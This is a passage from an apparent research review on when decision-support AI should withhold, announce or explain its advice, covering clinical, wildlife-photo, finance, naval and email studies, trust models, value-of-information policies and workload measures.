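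Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the notice as the absence of a diagnosis. They also suggest that the visible scores may have brought the other conditions to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may think she has explained the breathlessness and look less hard for pneumonia. But under either explanation, clinicians should also have treated the hidden condition less often in patients who didn't have it, and they didn't. At face value, they became worse at telling who had the condition. The estimates are too imprecise to settle this, because the 95% confidence interval for unnecessary treatment after a deferral runs from 19% to 68%.

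Before the first score appeared, clinicians in the deferral group had to tick a statement explaining that the notice meant the system "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The clear notice and compulsory check were not enough to make them treat silence as neutral.

Experience with such tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool in practice, withholding advice brought accuracy back to its unaided level of 61%, and missed treatments rose by 2 points. Among the 181 who had not, accuracy recovered only from 52% to 55%, against 64% without AI, and missed treatments rose by 13 points. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Everyone treated the unaided patients first, so tiredness could have caused the later mistakes, but the difference between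 the groups counts against this because tiredness should have affected both.

### When a notice helps

In the Serengeti experiment, the notice of deferral improved people's decisions. Bondi and colleagues had each participant judge 80 photographs, 20 with each kind of message. The AI had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know that. Photographs with no message were therefore cases of silent withholding, and those with only the notice were cases of announced withholding.

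| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction | about 57% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages in the paper. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points over no message (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues think participants concentrated harder because they took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult. They would need other data, such as response times, to check this.

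The gap could also have arisen because participants who had seen notices on other photographs assumed that an unmarked one was routine and looked at it less carefully. Nobody worked entirely without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the notice made people more careful or its absence made them less careful. In either case, announced withholding did better than silent withholding.

The notice also seems to have protected people from wrong predictions. On photographs the AI had misclassified, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Participants in the other three conditions were right about half the time, including those who saw the same wrong predictions with a notice. Without a notice, the AI's prediction changed about 8% of answers overall, 11.6% when people were unsure and 4.5% when they were confident, so it most influenced the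 people least able to correct it.

Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better with the notice, but Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other tasks and users. The clinicians' results support that doubt. One difference is that a participant in the Serengeti study had one question to answer and got either a prediction or none, whereas a clinician saw a notice for one condition beside scores for the others. The clinician could easily take that notice to mean that the system had not found the condition.

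### What users can infer from silence

A user who sees no recommendation can't tell why from the blank screen. The case may be hard, there may be nothing to report, or the system may have failed. With the learned advising policies described earlier, the system may also have predicted that she would manage without help. She should look harder at a hard case, can relax if there is nothing to report, and should stop relying on a failed system until somebody repairs it.

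Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system checks 1,000 breathless patients for pneumonia and raises an alert only when it finds the disease likely.

| System's assessment | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Screen with announced withholding | Screen with silent withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia likely | 220 | 200 | Alert | Alert |
| Pneumonia unlikely | 580 | 20 | Blank | Blank |
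| Unsure | 200 | 80 | Notice of deferral | Blank |

If the system shows a notice whenever it withholds advice, a blank screen means a 3% chance of pneumonia and a notice means a 40% chance. If it withholds advice silently, both groups get a blank screen, so the clinician can't tell them apart, and a blank screen means a 13% chance.

If the clinician goes by the screen alone and orders a further test whenever the chance is above 10%, notices lead her to test 200 of the 780 patients without an alert, finding 80 cases and missing 20. Under silent withholding, if she knows that a blank screen can mean the system is unsure, she tests all 780 and finds 100 cases. If she doesn't know, she takes every blank screen to mean a 3% chance, tests nobody and misses all 100. Silent withholding is riskier because she can't tell the patients the system is unsure about from those it has cleared, so she has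 no reason to give them extra attention.

Research on misinformation has found that people do make this mistake. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes earlier work by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that when some false items carried warnings, people trusted the unlabelled ones more because they assumed these had passed a fact check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights fallacies in web texts, raises the same concern that users may assume a passage without highlights has no problems. Clinicians have more training and more at stake than someone scrolling through posts, so the effect may be weaker in a hospital. But the reasoning is the same, and it is sound whenever the system flags everything it finds.

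The harm from silent withholding depends on what users expect to see. If a system normally shows a score for every patient, a missing score is easy to notice, and the clinician is more likely to suspect a fault than to feel reassured. If she has to record her decision before any advice appears, silence can't influence that first decision. A system that shows only alerts has neither safeguard, so the clinician may take silence as reassurance.

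Wolczynski and colleagues warn that users may interpret unexplained silence as failure, incompetence or arbitrary withholding. Their 2026 experiment didn't test this, because everyone who faced silence had read an explanation of it.

### What silence does to later advice

Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people online to find out how withholding affects later advice. They excluded participants who failed bot checks, an attention check or a question about the instructions, which left 455. Each made eight decisions about personal finance. In one, they had $20,000 in a retirement account, invested in a money-market fund, and planned to leave it there for 30 years. Two options were good (a mix of broad stock and bond funds, or a fund that adjusts its investments over time) and three were poor, such as putting everything into a single technology company.

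Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they or the AI had been right. The 213 people in the control group received advice every time. For the other 242, the AI advised on the first two decisions. On two of the next four, chosen at random, it withheld its advice and the screen read "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, always for a good option that they had not chosen. Acceptance is the share of these recommendations that people adopted.

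Before they started, participants rated their financial skills on three questions. The 115 people with the highest scores, roughly the top quarter, count as experts in the analysis, though many had no professional expertise. This group was much more confident than the others, but its first answers were only slightly more accurate.

| | Experts, always advised | Experts, advice sometimes withheld | Others, always advised | Others, advice sometimes withheld |
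|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, last two decisions | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Burden of dealing with the AI (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Final accuracy, decisions 3 to 6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Final accuracy, last two decisions | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

Acceptance rose by 15.1 points among the experts and fell by 5.3 points among the others. This supports the preregistered hypothesis that withholding would have a more positive effect on experts. In a logistic regression of the odds of accepting advice, the interaction between withholding and expertise had a coefficient of 0.89 (p = 0.027), or 1.05 (p = 0.016) with controls for initial confidence and other differences. The effect of withholding on the probability of acceptance was about 19 points more positive for experts.

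The evidence that the two groups respond differently is stronger than the evidence for how either group responds. The fall among non-experts was not significant in the main models, where the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 3. It was significant in a further check on 228 people who had made an early mistake. The rise among experts, taken alone and without controls, is also just short of significance (p of about 0.07, based on the published standard errors).

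Before the system withheld any advice, experts who first chose a poor option accepted advice at similar rates in the withholding group (60.6%) and the control group (56.7%). Afterwards, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%. Withholding seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it made experts more willing to accept advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the decline in the control group was uncertain (p = 0.082).

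### Why experts might welcome less advice

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to cognitive burden, the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgment. After the last decision, participants rated how mentally demanding the AI was to understand, how hard it was to know when to rely on it, and how much effort it took to recognize which information mattered. Withholding advice reduced the experts' average burden by about half a point and left the others' unchanged. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.024).

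Burden probably explains less of the change in acceptance than the paper suggests. The paper estimates that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), out of a total rise of about 15. It also reports that withholding had almost no effect once burden was taken into account. But that analysis assumed the remaining effect was the same for experts and non-experts, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other could cancel out. People also rated their burden after making their final choices, so someone who had just rejected two recommendations might have called the AI demanding for that reason.

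A competing explanation is that confident people in the control group may have grown tired of an adviser that contradicted them without good reason. Where the other group saw no advice, the control group saw a recommendation for whichever good option they had not picked, so many people had to consider switching from one good answer to another. In the first six decisions, the control group met about three disagreements, and the group with withheld advice met about one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no relationship between how many disagreements control-group experts met and how much advice they accepted later, but with only 55 such experts, the check could have missed one.

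The scarcity effect that Noti and Chen proposed is another possible explanation, but withholding did not significantly change how much confidence these experts had in the AI's recommendations. The effect also varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not detectably with their actual accuracy, so a system that adapts to users' test scores would be using the wrong measure.

### What the withheld advice was worth

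More acceptance is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In an exploratory analysis of the last two decisions, withholding advice had a more positive effect on experts' final accuracy than on other participants' (p = 0.036). Experts whose advice was sometimes withheld were right 87% of the time in the end, compared with 78% for experts who always got advice. They were also more accurate before seeing any advice (71% compared with 65%), and the analysis adjusted for this. Judging by these averages, they corrected about 55% of their wrong first answers, while experts who always got advice corrected about 37%.

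But participants also lost the help of the advice they did not see. Over the last six decisions in this experiment, experts averaged about five correct answers whether or not the AI withheld advice. Non-experts averaged about 5.5 when the AI always gave advice and 5.1 when it withheld some.

This comparison puts withholding at a disadvantage as a way of handling doubtful advice, because every recommendation was correct. The AI could only withhold good advice, and nobody could be misled by accepting too much. Wolczynski and colleagues designed the experiment this way to separate people's reactions to silence from any improvement in the advice. If some of the advice had been wrong, the experts' greater willingness to accept it could have done harm as well as good.

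Participants were also told that the AI advised only when its recommendations would be "highly valuable" and that its advice reflected high confidence. Neither was true, since the computer chose at random when to withhold advice, but participants had little chance to notice in a session of about 15 minutes with no feedback. A real system that stayed silent in an obviously easy case, or gave wrong advice, might quickly lose users' goodwill. The control group read equally favorable instructions about constant advice, so praise alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups. But the results provide little evidence about how people respond to unexplained silence.

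### Staying silent when the user is already looking

The finance experiment withheld good advice at random, whereas Van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen (2011), in *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support*, studied a system whose advice was often wrong and which held back for a reason. They expected the most restrained version of the system to perform best, but the results did not confirm this.

Forty college students played a simplified naval task, which van Maanen describes in his dissertation. A screen showed 24 contacts around the student's own ship, and the student had to keep the five most threatening ones marked as the situation changed. Threat depended equally on a contact's speed, heading, distance and whether it was in a sea lane. Each student did four ten-minute trials, one for each kind of support:

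- **No support:** the student worked alone.
- **Fixed support:** the system highlighted the five contacts it ranked as most threatening.
- **Liberal support:** it highlighted the contacts most worth reconsidering, namely the two weakest threats the student had marked and the three strongest the student had not.
- **Conservative support:** it highlighted those same contacts, but only if a model of the student's attention indicated that they were being neglected.

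The researchers added errors so that, on average, half of the system's top five contacts were wrong. Fixed support amounted to a recommendation that students could copy. The other two versions only directed students' attention and left the decision to them. Van Maanen and his colleagues reasoned that students who had to decide for themselves would stay more involved, catch more of the system's errors and perform better, especially with the conservative version.

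The comparison between liberal and conservative support is the most relevant here, because they differed only in how readily the system withheld highlights. Fixed support also differed from both in what the highlights meant. But the conservative system withheld highlights based on the student's attention, regardless of how likely they were to be wrong. It could withhold a correct highlight because the student was already looking at the contact, and show a wrong one because the student had sensibly ignored the contact. A system that withheld its least reliable highlights might have done better.

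The silence was also ambiguous. With fixed support, a missing highlight meant that the system ranked the contact outside the top five. With conservative support, it could mean either that the system rated the contact as unimportant or that it assumed the student had already noticed it. Van Maanen cites earlier research in which highlighting made people worse at detecting important objects that the automation had mistakenly left unmarked. Students who took a missing highlight to mean that a contact was unimportant could have overlooked important contacts with any of the three kinds of support. Conservative support left more contacts unhighlighted and so gave students more chances to make this mistake. That may be one reason it did not perform best, although the experiment did not test this.

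Students who were good at the task without help did trust the system more when it adapted its support to them. The researchers measured trust by asking students after each trial to estimate how often the system had been correct. Similarly, in the finance experiment, people who thought they were skilled became more receptive to an adviser that sometimes stayed silent. But every version of the naval system had the same average error rate, so greater accuracy does not explain the higher trust. A navy that chose the version its best operators trusted most might not get the one that helped them perform best.

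## Whether the user or the system should judge when to trust advice

A user can decide whether to trust a recommendation when the system gives arguments for it, but if the system withholds the recommendation, that decision has already been made, perhaps through a threshold an engineer set or a model that predicts what she would do with the advice. A clinician who isn't shown the pneumonia score still decides whether to give antibiotics, but she can't decide whether to consider the score. The choice between the two designs depends partly on whether the user or the system judges more accurately when to trust advice, and partly on what the user is owed.

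In a direct test of the two strategies, the system would show some people doubtful recommendations with arguments for and against them, and withhold the same recommendations from others. None of the experiments described so far does this, so the comparison has to rely on similar tests.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported their answer. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Judging by the title, performance was the same but there was a hidden bias, so accuracy alone may be a poor way to compare these designs. But the fifth group never got a recommendation, whereas a system that withholds only doubtful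 advice would still show the rest.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) comes closer to the question of who should judge. Its system estimates, for each case, how likely the person is to be right and how likely the AI is. The experiment compares four ways of using such estimates:

| What the user sees | Who judges whether to trust the AI |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and the AI's confidence | The user, without an estimate of her own accuracy |
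| The recommendation and both estimates | The user |
| The recommendation at once if the AI is likelier to be right, otherwise after her own answer | The user, in an order the system chooses |
| The recommendation only if the AI is likelier to be right | The system |

The second and fourth rows use the same estimates but differ in who acts on them. A designer with a good model of when the user needs help can therefore either show the user the model's output or have the system act on it without asking.

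### Keeping score of the user and the aid

*Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes three designs that give the machine progressively more of the judgment about when to trust advice. The designs respond to the finding that people often misjudge how reliable they and their decision aids are. In the first, the machine reports how accurate the user and the aid have been, and the user decides whose answer to follow. In the second, the machine makes this "reliance decision", either as a suggestion or automatically, and the user may have a veto. In the third, the user and the machine each make a reliance decision, and the machine then makes a "meta-reliance decision" by choosing between the two.

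All three designs need the user and the aid to answer the same question independently, and the correct answer to become known soon afterwards. The number-sequence task from the TNO study of under-reliance meets these conditions.

The researchers set out the mathematics in *Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust* (2007). The machine treats each party's answers as flips of a biased coin and estimates the bias from past results:

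**trust = (right answers + 1) / (right answers + wrong answers + 3)**

Trust starts at 1/3, the chance of guessing the right number out of three. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each success rate is. By Bayes' rule, a right answer adds one to the distribution's first parameter and a wrong answer adds one to its second, so the machine only has to count each kind. To give recent trials more weight, it can shrink the old counts by a fixed factor before adding each new result.

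The machine keeps four records, one for each party's predictions and one for each party's reliance decisions. In one trial the researchers describe, the student predicts 3 and the aid predicts 2. The student decides to stay with 3, but the correct number is 2. The table shows what the machine does in this trial, using invented counts from 13 earlier trials and giving those counts full weight.

| Record | Right and wrong so far | Trust before | Answer in this trial | Trust after |
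|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's predictions | 6 and 7 | 0.44 | 3 (wrong) | 0.41 |
| Aid's predictions | 9 and 4 | 0.63 | 2 (right) | 0.65 |
| Student's reliance decisions | 7 and 6 | 0.50 | 3 (wrong) | 0.47 |
| Aid's reliance decisions | 8 and 5 | 0.56 | 2 (right) | 0.59 |

The aid first compares the two records of predictions. Its own value, 0.63, is higher than the student's 0.44, so it selects its own answer, 2. The student has decided otherwise, so the aid compares the two records of reliance decisions. Its value is again higher, at 0.56 to 0.50, and 2 becomes the final answer. When the correct number appears, the aid adds one right or wrong answer to each record. The student's trust values fall and the aid's rise, so the student will need a run of successes before the aid selects his judgment over its own.

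The researchers tested the model on the records of 43 students, who had each done two runs of 101 trials without it. The students' final answers were right 66% of the time. This would have risen to 70% if the machine had made the reliance decision, and to 69% if it had made the meta-reliance decision. Both gains were statistically significant.

These gains are weaker evidence for machine judgment than they seem. In 48% of the trials, either the student or the aid had predicted correctly, but not both. The students picked the correct prediction in 59% of these trials and the model in 66%. But the aid was correct in 66% of them, so always following it would have done about as well as the model. The model uses only how often the student and the aid have each been right, and no information about the case at hand, so it can't identify the cases in which a generally weaker judge is right.

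The students had also read that people and the software were both right about 70% of the time, while the published figures imply that the students were right about 55% of the time on their own. Some of their misplaced self-trust may have come from believing the 70% figure. Just telling them their real accuracy, as in the first design, might have closed much of the gap, but this simulation didn't test that.

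### Showing misplaced trust or overriding it

The simulation could not show how people react when a machine decides for them when to trust advice. *Effects of Reliance Support on Team Performance by Advising and Adaptive Autonomy* (Van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 18 participants (ten women and eight men, average age 23). They worked in pairs at separate computers without talking. Each watched simulated video from two unmanned aircraft and decided whether ground troops should attack, help or leave alone each of 98 areas. A tank counted 2 points, a rebel 1, a civilian −1 and a car −2. A total of 3 or more meant attack, −3 or less meant help, and anything in between meant leave alone.

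For each area, the two participants and a decision aid each gave an answer. Each participant then saw all three answers and chose whether to rely on herself, her partner or the aid. Finally, the correct answer appeared.

For each of these three sources, the system estimated how much the participant trusted the source, based on her past choices, and how much a rational observer would trust it, based on its past results. The first estimate minus the second was positive if she trusted the source too much and negative if she trusted it too little. Van Maanen explains in his dissertation how the two kinds of support used this difference.

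The first kind of system displayed an arrow next to any source for which the difference was larger than 0.08 in either direction, and left the choice to the participant. The second kind added up the sizes of the three differences. If the sum was at most 0.20, the participant chose. If it was between 0.20 and 0.25, she had to confirm her choice by pressing a key, or the system's choice would stand. Above 0.25, the system chose, following the source that a rational observer would trust most. For example, if the differences were 0.15 for the aid, 0.04 for the participant's partner and 0.03 for herself, the first system would show one arrow, next to the aid. The second would ask her to confirm her choice, because the sum is 0.22. If the difference for the aid grew to 0.20, the sum would be 0.27 and the second system would choose.

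Everyone worked without support, with the arrows, and with the system that could take over, in varying order. The performance score is 1 minus the average penalty, where the penalty is 1 for confusing "attack" with "help" and 0.5 for a smaller mistake. Satisfaction runs from 1 (terrible) to 5 (fantastic).

| Support | Average team performance | Median satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | – |
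| Arrows showing over-trust or under-trust | 0.894 | 3 |
| System takes over the reliance decision | 0.870 | 2 |

The differences in performance were not significant (p = 0.15), but participants were significantly less satisfied with the system that took over (p = 0.02). The text describes performance as "somewhat higher" with both kinds of support, but the average for the system that took over was slightly lower than with no support. The published abstract calls the results promising, which is generous. The test's degrees of freedom fit 13 people rather than 18, so the analysis seems to have left some participants out. The descriptions of the arrows also conflict, since an upward arrow means in one passage that the participant should rely more on a source and in another that she already trusts it too much.

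An obvious explanation for the lack of improvement is that the system wasn't significantly better than the participants at deciding whom to rely on, so letting it decide could hardly help, however well it chose when to take over. Van Maanen also suggests that participants may have put less effort into the task when the system took over, or that the arrows may have distracted them from the video.

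Weaker participants seemed to benefit most, but the way the gain was calculated could produce this pattern by itself. The regression coefficients relating unaided performance to the gain from support were −0.76 for the arrows and −0.74 for the system that took over, both clearly significant. The gain is a participant's supported score minus her unaided score, so someone who had an unlucky unaided session will look both incompetent and greatly improved. Given the published spread of the scores, coefficients of about −0.83 and −0.79 would appear even if people's scores in different conditions were unrelated. Participants had done an extra unsupported session to tune the trust models, and its score could have served as a separate measure of competence.

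Halfway through each condition, the task became harder because there were about twice as many objects and they were partly camouflaged. Van Maanen and his co-workers expected support to help more in the harder half, but found no significant difference (p = 0.52).

Both TNO models evaluate a source by its record. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) notes that research on trust mostly explains how people come to trust a system and how that trust affects their reliance on it, and is less useful for deciding whether a particular recommendation deserves trust. A good record is a reason to follow the aid in general, but when the system doubts a recommendation, it has a specific reason to expect that recommendation to be an exception.

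### Showing advice when it should reduce error

A more recent approach tries to predict what advice would do in each particular case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of information for a case x as

**VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)**

Here r₀ is the expected loss when a person decides without the advice, and r₁ is the expected loss when she sees it. If all mistakes are equally bad, these are her chances of being wrong. Berger and colleagues' formula gives the same quantity for a whole set of cases, but here the system estimates it separately for each case.

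Suppose the system may show advice in at most 30% of cases, because advice costs money or takes attention. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is to rank cases by their value of information and show advice in the top 30%, except where the value is negative. The threshold for showing advice is therefore zero or the value at which the 30% limit is reached, whichever is higher.

Nobody can observe both losses for one person and one case, since she either sees the advice or doesn't. The researchers therefore use decisions by different people about the same cases, some with advice and some without, and train a model of human error for each group. Their version first estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct, and then how often people go wrong when it is:

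**chance of error = sum over answers y of P(y is correct) × P(person errs, if y is correct)**

In an invented example, people without advice miss 40% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. With advice, they miss 20% and wrongly flag 30%.

| Chance that the email is fraudulent | Error without advice | Error with advice | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31% | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 23% | +8 points |
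| 30% | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19% | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 27% | −8 points |

The policy would show advice on the first email and withhold it on the second, although the system is equally uncertain about both. This is an advantage over a plain confidence threshold, which would treat them alike.

Giacchetta and colleagues tried the policy on recorded decisions about real emails and about noisy photographs of 16 kinds of object. For the emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with constant advice. Accuracy reached about 81% when the policy could show advice on up to 30% of emails, but as that limit rose, accuracy eventually fell slightly below the level without advice. By then the policy had started to show advice on emails where it wrongly expected a benefit. For the photographs, accuracy was 77% without advice, 85% with constant advice, and at most 86% with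 the policy.

The method assumes that a user who gets no advice decides as she would with no AI, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not decide that way. The estimates also describe an average person, so a policy built on them will treat an expert as average.

### Letting users choose when to see advice

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments, one with 272 people judging emails and one with 273 judging photographs, in which either the policy or the participant chose when the AI's advice would appear. Each participant judged 20 items, and some could receive advice on up to 6 of them and others on up to 14. The advice was a single answer for the emails and a set of likely answers for the photographs. When the policy withheld advice, participants saw a message that the AI had determined that assistance was not required.

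| Task and limit | Advice seen, user's choice | Advice seen, policy's choice | Accuracy, user's choice | Accuracy, policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, up to 6 | 3.7 | 6 | 73% | 75% |
| Photographs, up to 14 | 6.0 | 14 | 81% | 84% |
| Emails, up to 6 | 3.9 | 5 | 82% | 81% |
| Emails, up to 14 | 6.4 | 9 | 84% | 84% |

People whose advice the policy chose were significantly more accurate on photographs (80% against 77% overall, p = 0.025), but there was no significant difference on emails.

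The policy's advantage on photographs may have come from showing people more advice. Advice helped with nearly every photograph in the recorded data, and with a limit of 14 the policy showed more than twice as many recommendations as people asked for. The payment rule discouraged asking, since the five most accurate participants won a £5 bonus and ties went to those who had made fewer requests. Giacchetta and colleagues used this rule so that people would ask only when they needed help, and they say the design can't separate the effect of which items came with advice from the effect of how much advice people saw. A comparison in which both groups saw the same number of recommendations would show whether the policy is better than people at choosing when to show advice.

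People and the policy chose different items. With the lower limit, the policy would have chosen 40% of the photographs and 31% of the emails on which people asked for advice. Random requests would have matched the policy about 30% and 25% of the time, so people agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. With the higher limit, 87% of the photographs and 56% of the emails matched, compared with about 70% and 45% by chance.

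On emails that the policy selected for advice, people also followed the AI more often when they had asked for its help (96% of the time) than when the policy had provided it (85%). They reported less trust in the system when the policy decided when to give advice (3.04 against 3.32 on a five-point scale). Neither difference was significant for the photographs. If the people who received email advice from the policy had followed all of it, their accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85%.

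Giacchetta and colleagues relate this to evidence that people prefer outcomes they have brought about themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that people who ask for advice have probably not made up their minds, while the policy also shows advice to people who have, and they have more reason to reject it. Under either explanation, a policy that estimates the benefit of advice from one group of users may overstate it for people who never asked.

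The notice that help was not required was misleading because it suggested that the email was easy. The policy withholds advice when the predicted benefit is too small, which can happen with a difficult email if the advice would confuse people. The study found no sign that the notice made people falsely confident. When they answered wrongly without advice, people under the policy were less sure of their answers than people who chose for themselves whether to see advice. This comparison is only rough, because the two groups went without advice on different items.

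The experiments also provide little evidence about doubtful recommendations, because the advice people saw on items the policy had selected was wrong in only 75 of 1,227 email judgments and 86 of 1,827 photograph judgments.

### Autonomy, blame and the right to know

Even if following a policy led to better judgments about when to trust advice than users made themselves, a clinician could object that the choice of evidence was hers. This objection is weaker when the system withholds a score because the score is poor. A laboratory doesn't insult a doctor by discarding a contaminated blood sample. The objection is stronger when the system withholds a sound score because it predicts that she would misuse it. A colleague who withheld a useful opinion for that reason would be treating her as less than a full participant in the decision. If the prediction came from the behaviour of average users,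 she could also reasonably object that it wasn't about her.

Someone who favours withholding can answer that people often ask others to protect them from their own reactions. A radiologist who knows that a computer's marks distract her may want the system to hide them until she has read the images. Her consent justifies this rule if she chose it, understands roughly what it hides and can switch it off. It doesn't justify a hospital imposing the rule on everyone, and clinicians give little consent by merely continuing to use the software.

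When a system withholds advice, the user still has to decide whether to trust its policy for doing so, usually with nothing to examine. Van Maanen and colleagues suggest making the reasoning of such a system visible and adjustable, and letting the user veto it where necessary. They also warn that a system that misjudges when to step in can disrupt work and frustrate people until they stop using it. A veto helps only if the user can tell when the system has misjudged her, so she would need to know why it stepped in or held back.

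Giving arguments doesn't automatically leave the judgment with the user either. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) finds that people decide worse when their trust in an AI is extremely high or extremely low, and proposes that the AI adapt to it. When trust is low, for example, the assistant could add reasons that support its recommendation. But a system that chooses arguments for their effect on the user's trust is deciding how much she should trust it. If the recommendation is wrong and she was right to be wary, the extra reasons push her toward a mistake. This is a reason to select arguments, including those against the recommendation, by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the system's estimate of her trust.

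It is unfair to hide a score from a clinician and then blame her for the result, but showing her everything can be unfair too. If she follows a wrong score that came with a persuasive explanation, the hospital can point out that the evidence was on her screen, although the medical students' results suggest that few people in her position would have caught the mistake. Responsibility should follow control, so whoever sets a rule for withholding should answer for what it predictably hides, and whoever designs the arguments should answer for errors that users predictably can't detect. Responsibility would be very hard to assign under one arrangement in the aircraft experiment, where the system's choice stood if the participant didn't press a key in time.

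Finally, when a recommendation is doubtful, a user has a stronger claim to know that the system withheld it than to know what it was. A doubtful recommendation may hardly count as a conclusion, and a score of 51 out of 100 may not be worth a busy clinician's time. But a clinician who doesn't know that advice was withheld can't ask for it, look harder at the patient or complain about the rule. The patient has a similar interest, because he bears the consequences and didn't choose the policy.

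A hospital could meet part of this claim by recording every withheld recommendation and opening the record after the decision. That would protect the clinician from a misleading score while she was deciding and let auditors check whether the rule hides correct advice more often for some patients. It would also create a risk for her, because someone who reads the record after a bad outcome may treat a weak score as a clear warning, even though she never saw it. The record would therefore have to include what was on her screen and how reliable similar scores had been.

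## Workload and decision time

A clinician who reads the arguments for and against a pneumonia score has less time for the patient's file. If the system withholds the score, she has nothing extra to read but has to make the diagnosis unaided. In an invented example, the diagnosis takes her three minutes alone, and reading and weighing the arguments takes 40 seconds. The total is 3 minutes 40 seconds if she decides first and reads the arguments afterwards, but 1 minute 40 seconds if they let her skip two minutes of her own examination.

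Arguments save time only when they replace some of the user's own work. This does no harm if they save her a search for a laboratory result, but she may also skip the checks that would have caught a wrong recommendation.

### Measuring workload

Researchers measure workload by asking people about it, by timing or scoring their performance, or by recording physiological signals. The NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, asks people to rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure and gives a score from 0 to 100. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a task gets harder, theta waves (4–7 Hz) at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves (8–12 Hz)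 further back tend to weaken, so their index divides the first by the second:

**workload = theta power at the front / alpha power at the back**

These measures can disagree because each captures something different. A fast decision may mean the case was easy, or that the user gave up and accepted the advice. A questionnaire at the end of a session depends on memory, and a person who thinks she did badly may remember the work as harder. EEG can track effort during a single decision, but it can't separate the effort of reading an argument from the effort of judging the case. It also restricts the task. Zhang and colleagues had to give everyone a fixed six seconds per decision and could not use text, so they could measure neither decision time nor the work of reading a written argument.

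### Over-reliance on demanding cases

In one experiment, 34 people identified objects in 240 noisy images. They first answered alone and then saw the answer of an AI that was right 80% of the time. For half the images, a heatmap also showed which areas had most influenced the AI's answer. A clustering program sorted each person's first decisions into low and high workload, which matched the researchers' division of the images into easy and hard 79% of the time.

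With the AI's help, people were more accurate on low-workload images than either they or the AI had been alone, but less accurate on high-workload images than the AI alone. Their odds of resisting wrong advice on high-workload images were about a tenth of their odds on low-workload ones, and they were no better at accepting correct advice. The heatmaps made no significant difference in either case.

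Part of the drop in resistance comes from how the study counted over-reliance. When a person's first answer and the AI's were both wrong but different, switching to the AI's answer counted as over-reliance, while keeping the first answer didn't count at all. People's first answers are wrong more often on hard images, so this rule makes people look more over-reliant on those images even if they are no more willing to switch.

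The workload figures also come from the first decision, before the AI's answer or the heatmap appeared, so they don't measure whether explanations add effort. Over-reliance is most common on cases that have already taken a lot of effort. A system often has doubts about these cases too, so users will tend to see its arguments when they are already working hard.

### What reasons cost in seconds

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) measured separately how reasons and recommendations affect workload and decision time. They had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and route conditions such as traffic. The system recommended a vehicle in only one half of the session, and 82.5% of its recommendations were right.

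One group of students saw only the basic facts. A second group also saw bars showing the scores the system had calculated for each vehicle, and a third saw how it had calculated them. The table combines the second and third groups and gives times for correct decisions. The figures for the first group are estimates from the published averages.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
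| Basic facts only | about 84% | about 14 s |
| Recommendation only | about 86% | about 14 s |
| Added information only | 86% | 18.9 s |
| Recommendation and added information | 91% | 17.0 s |

The recommendation alone took no extra time and helped a little. When reasons came with a recommendation, they added about three seconds and nearly five points of accuracy. Students who got only the reasons took the longest and gained little, which counts against a design that withholds the advice but keeps its supporting analysis on the screen. The evidence for this difference is weak, though, because the interaction between recommendations and added information was not significant (p = 0.28).

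Recommendations shortened correct decisions by 1.3 seconds on average but did not change the students' workload ratings on the questionnaire. Added information lengthened decisions whether or not the students received a recommendation, but it significantly raised their workload ratings only when they received none.

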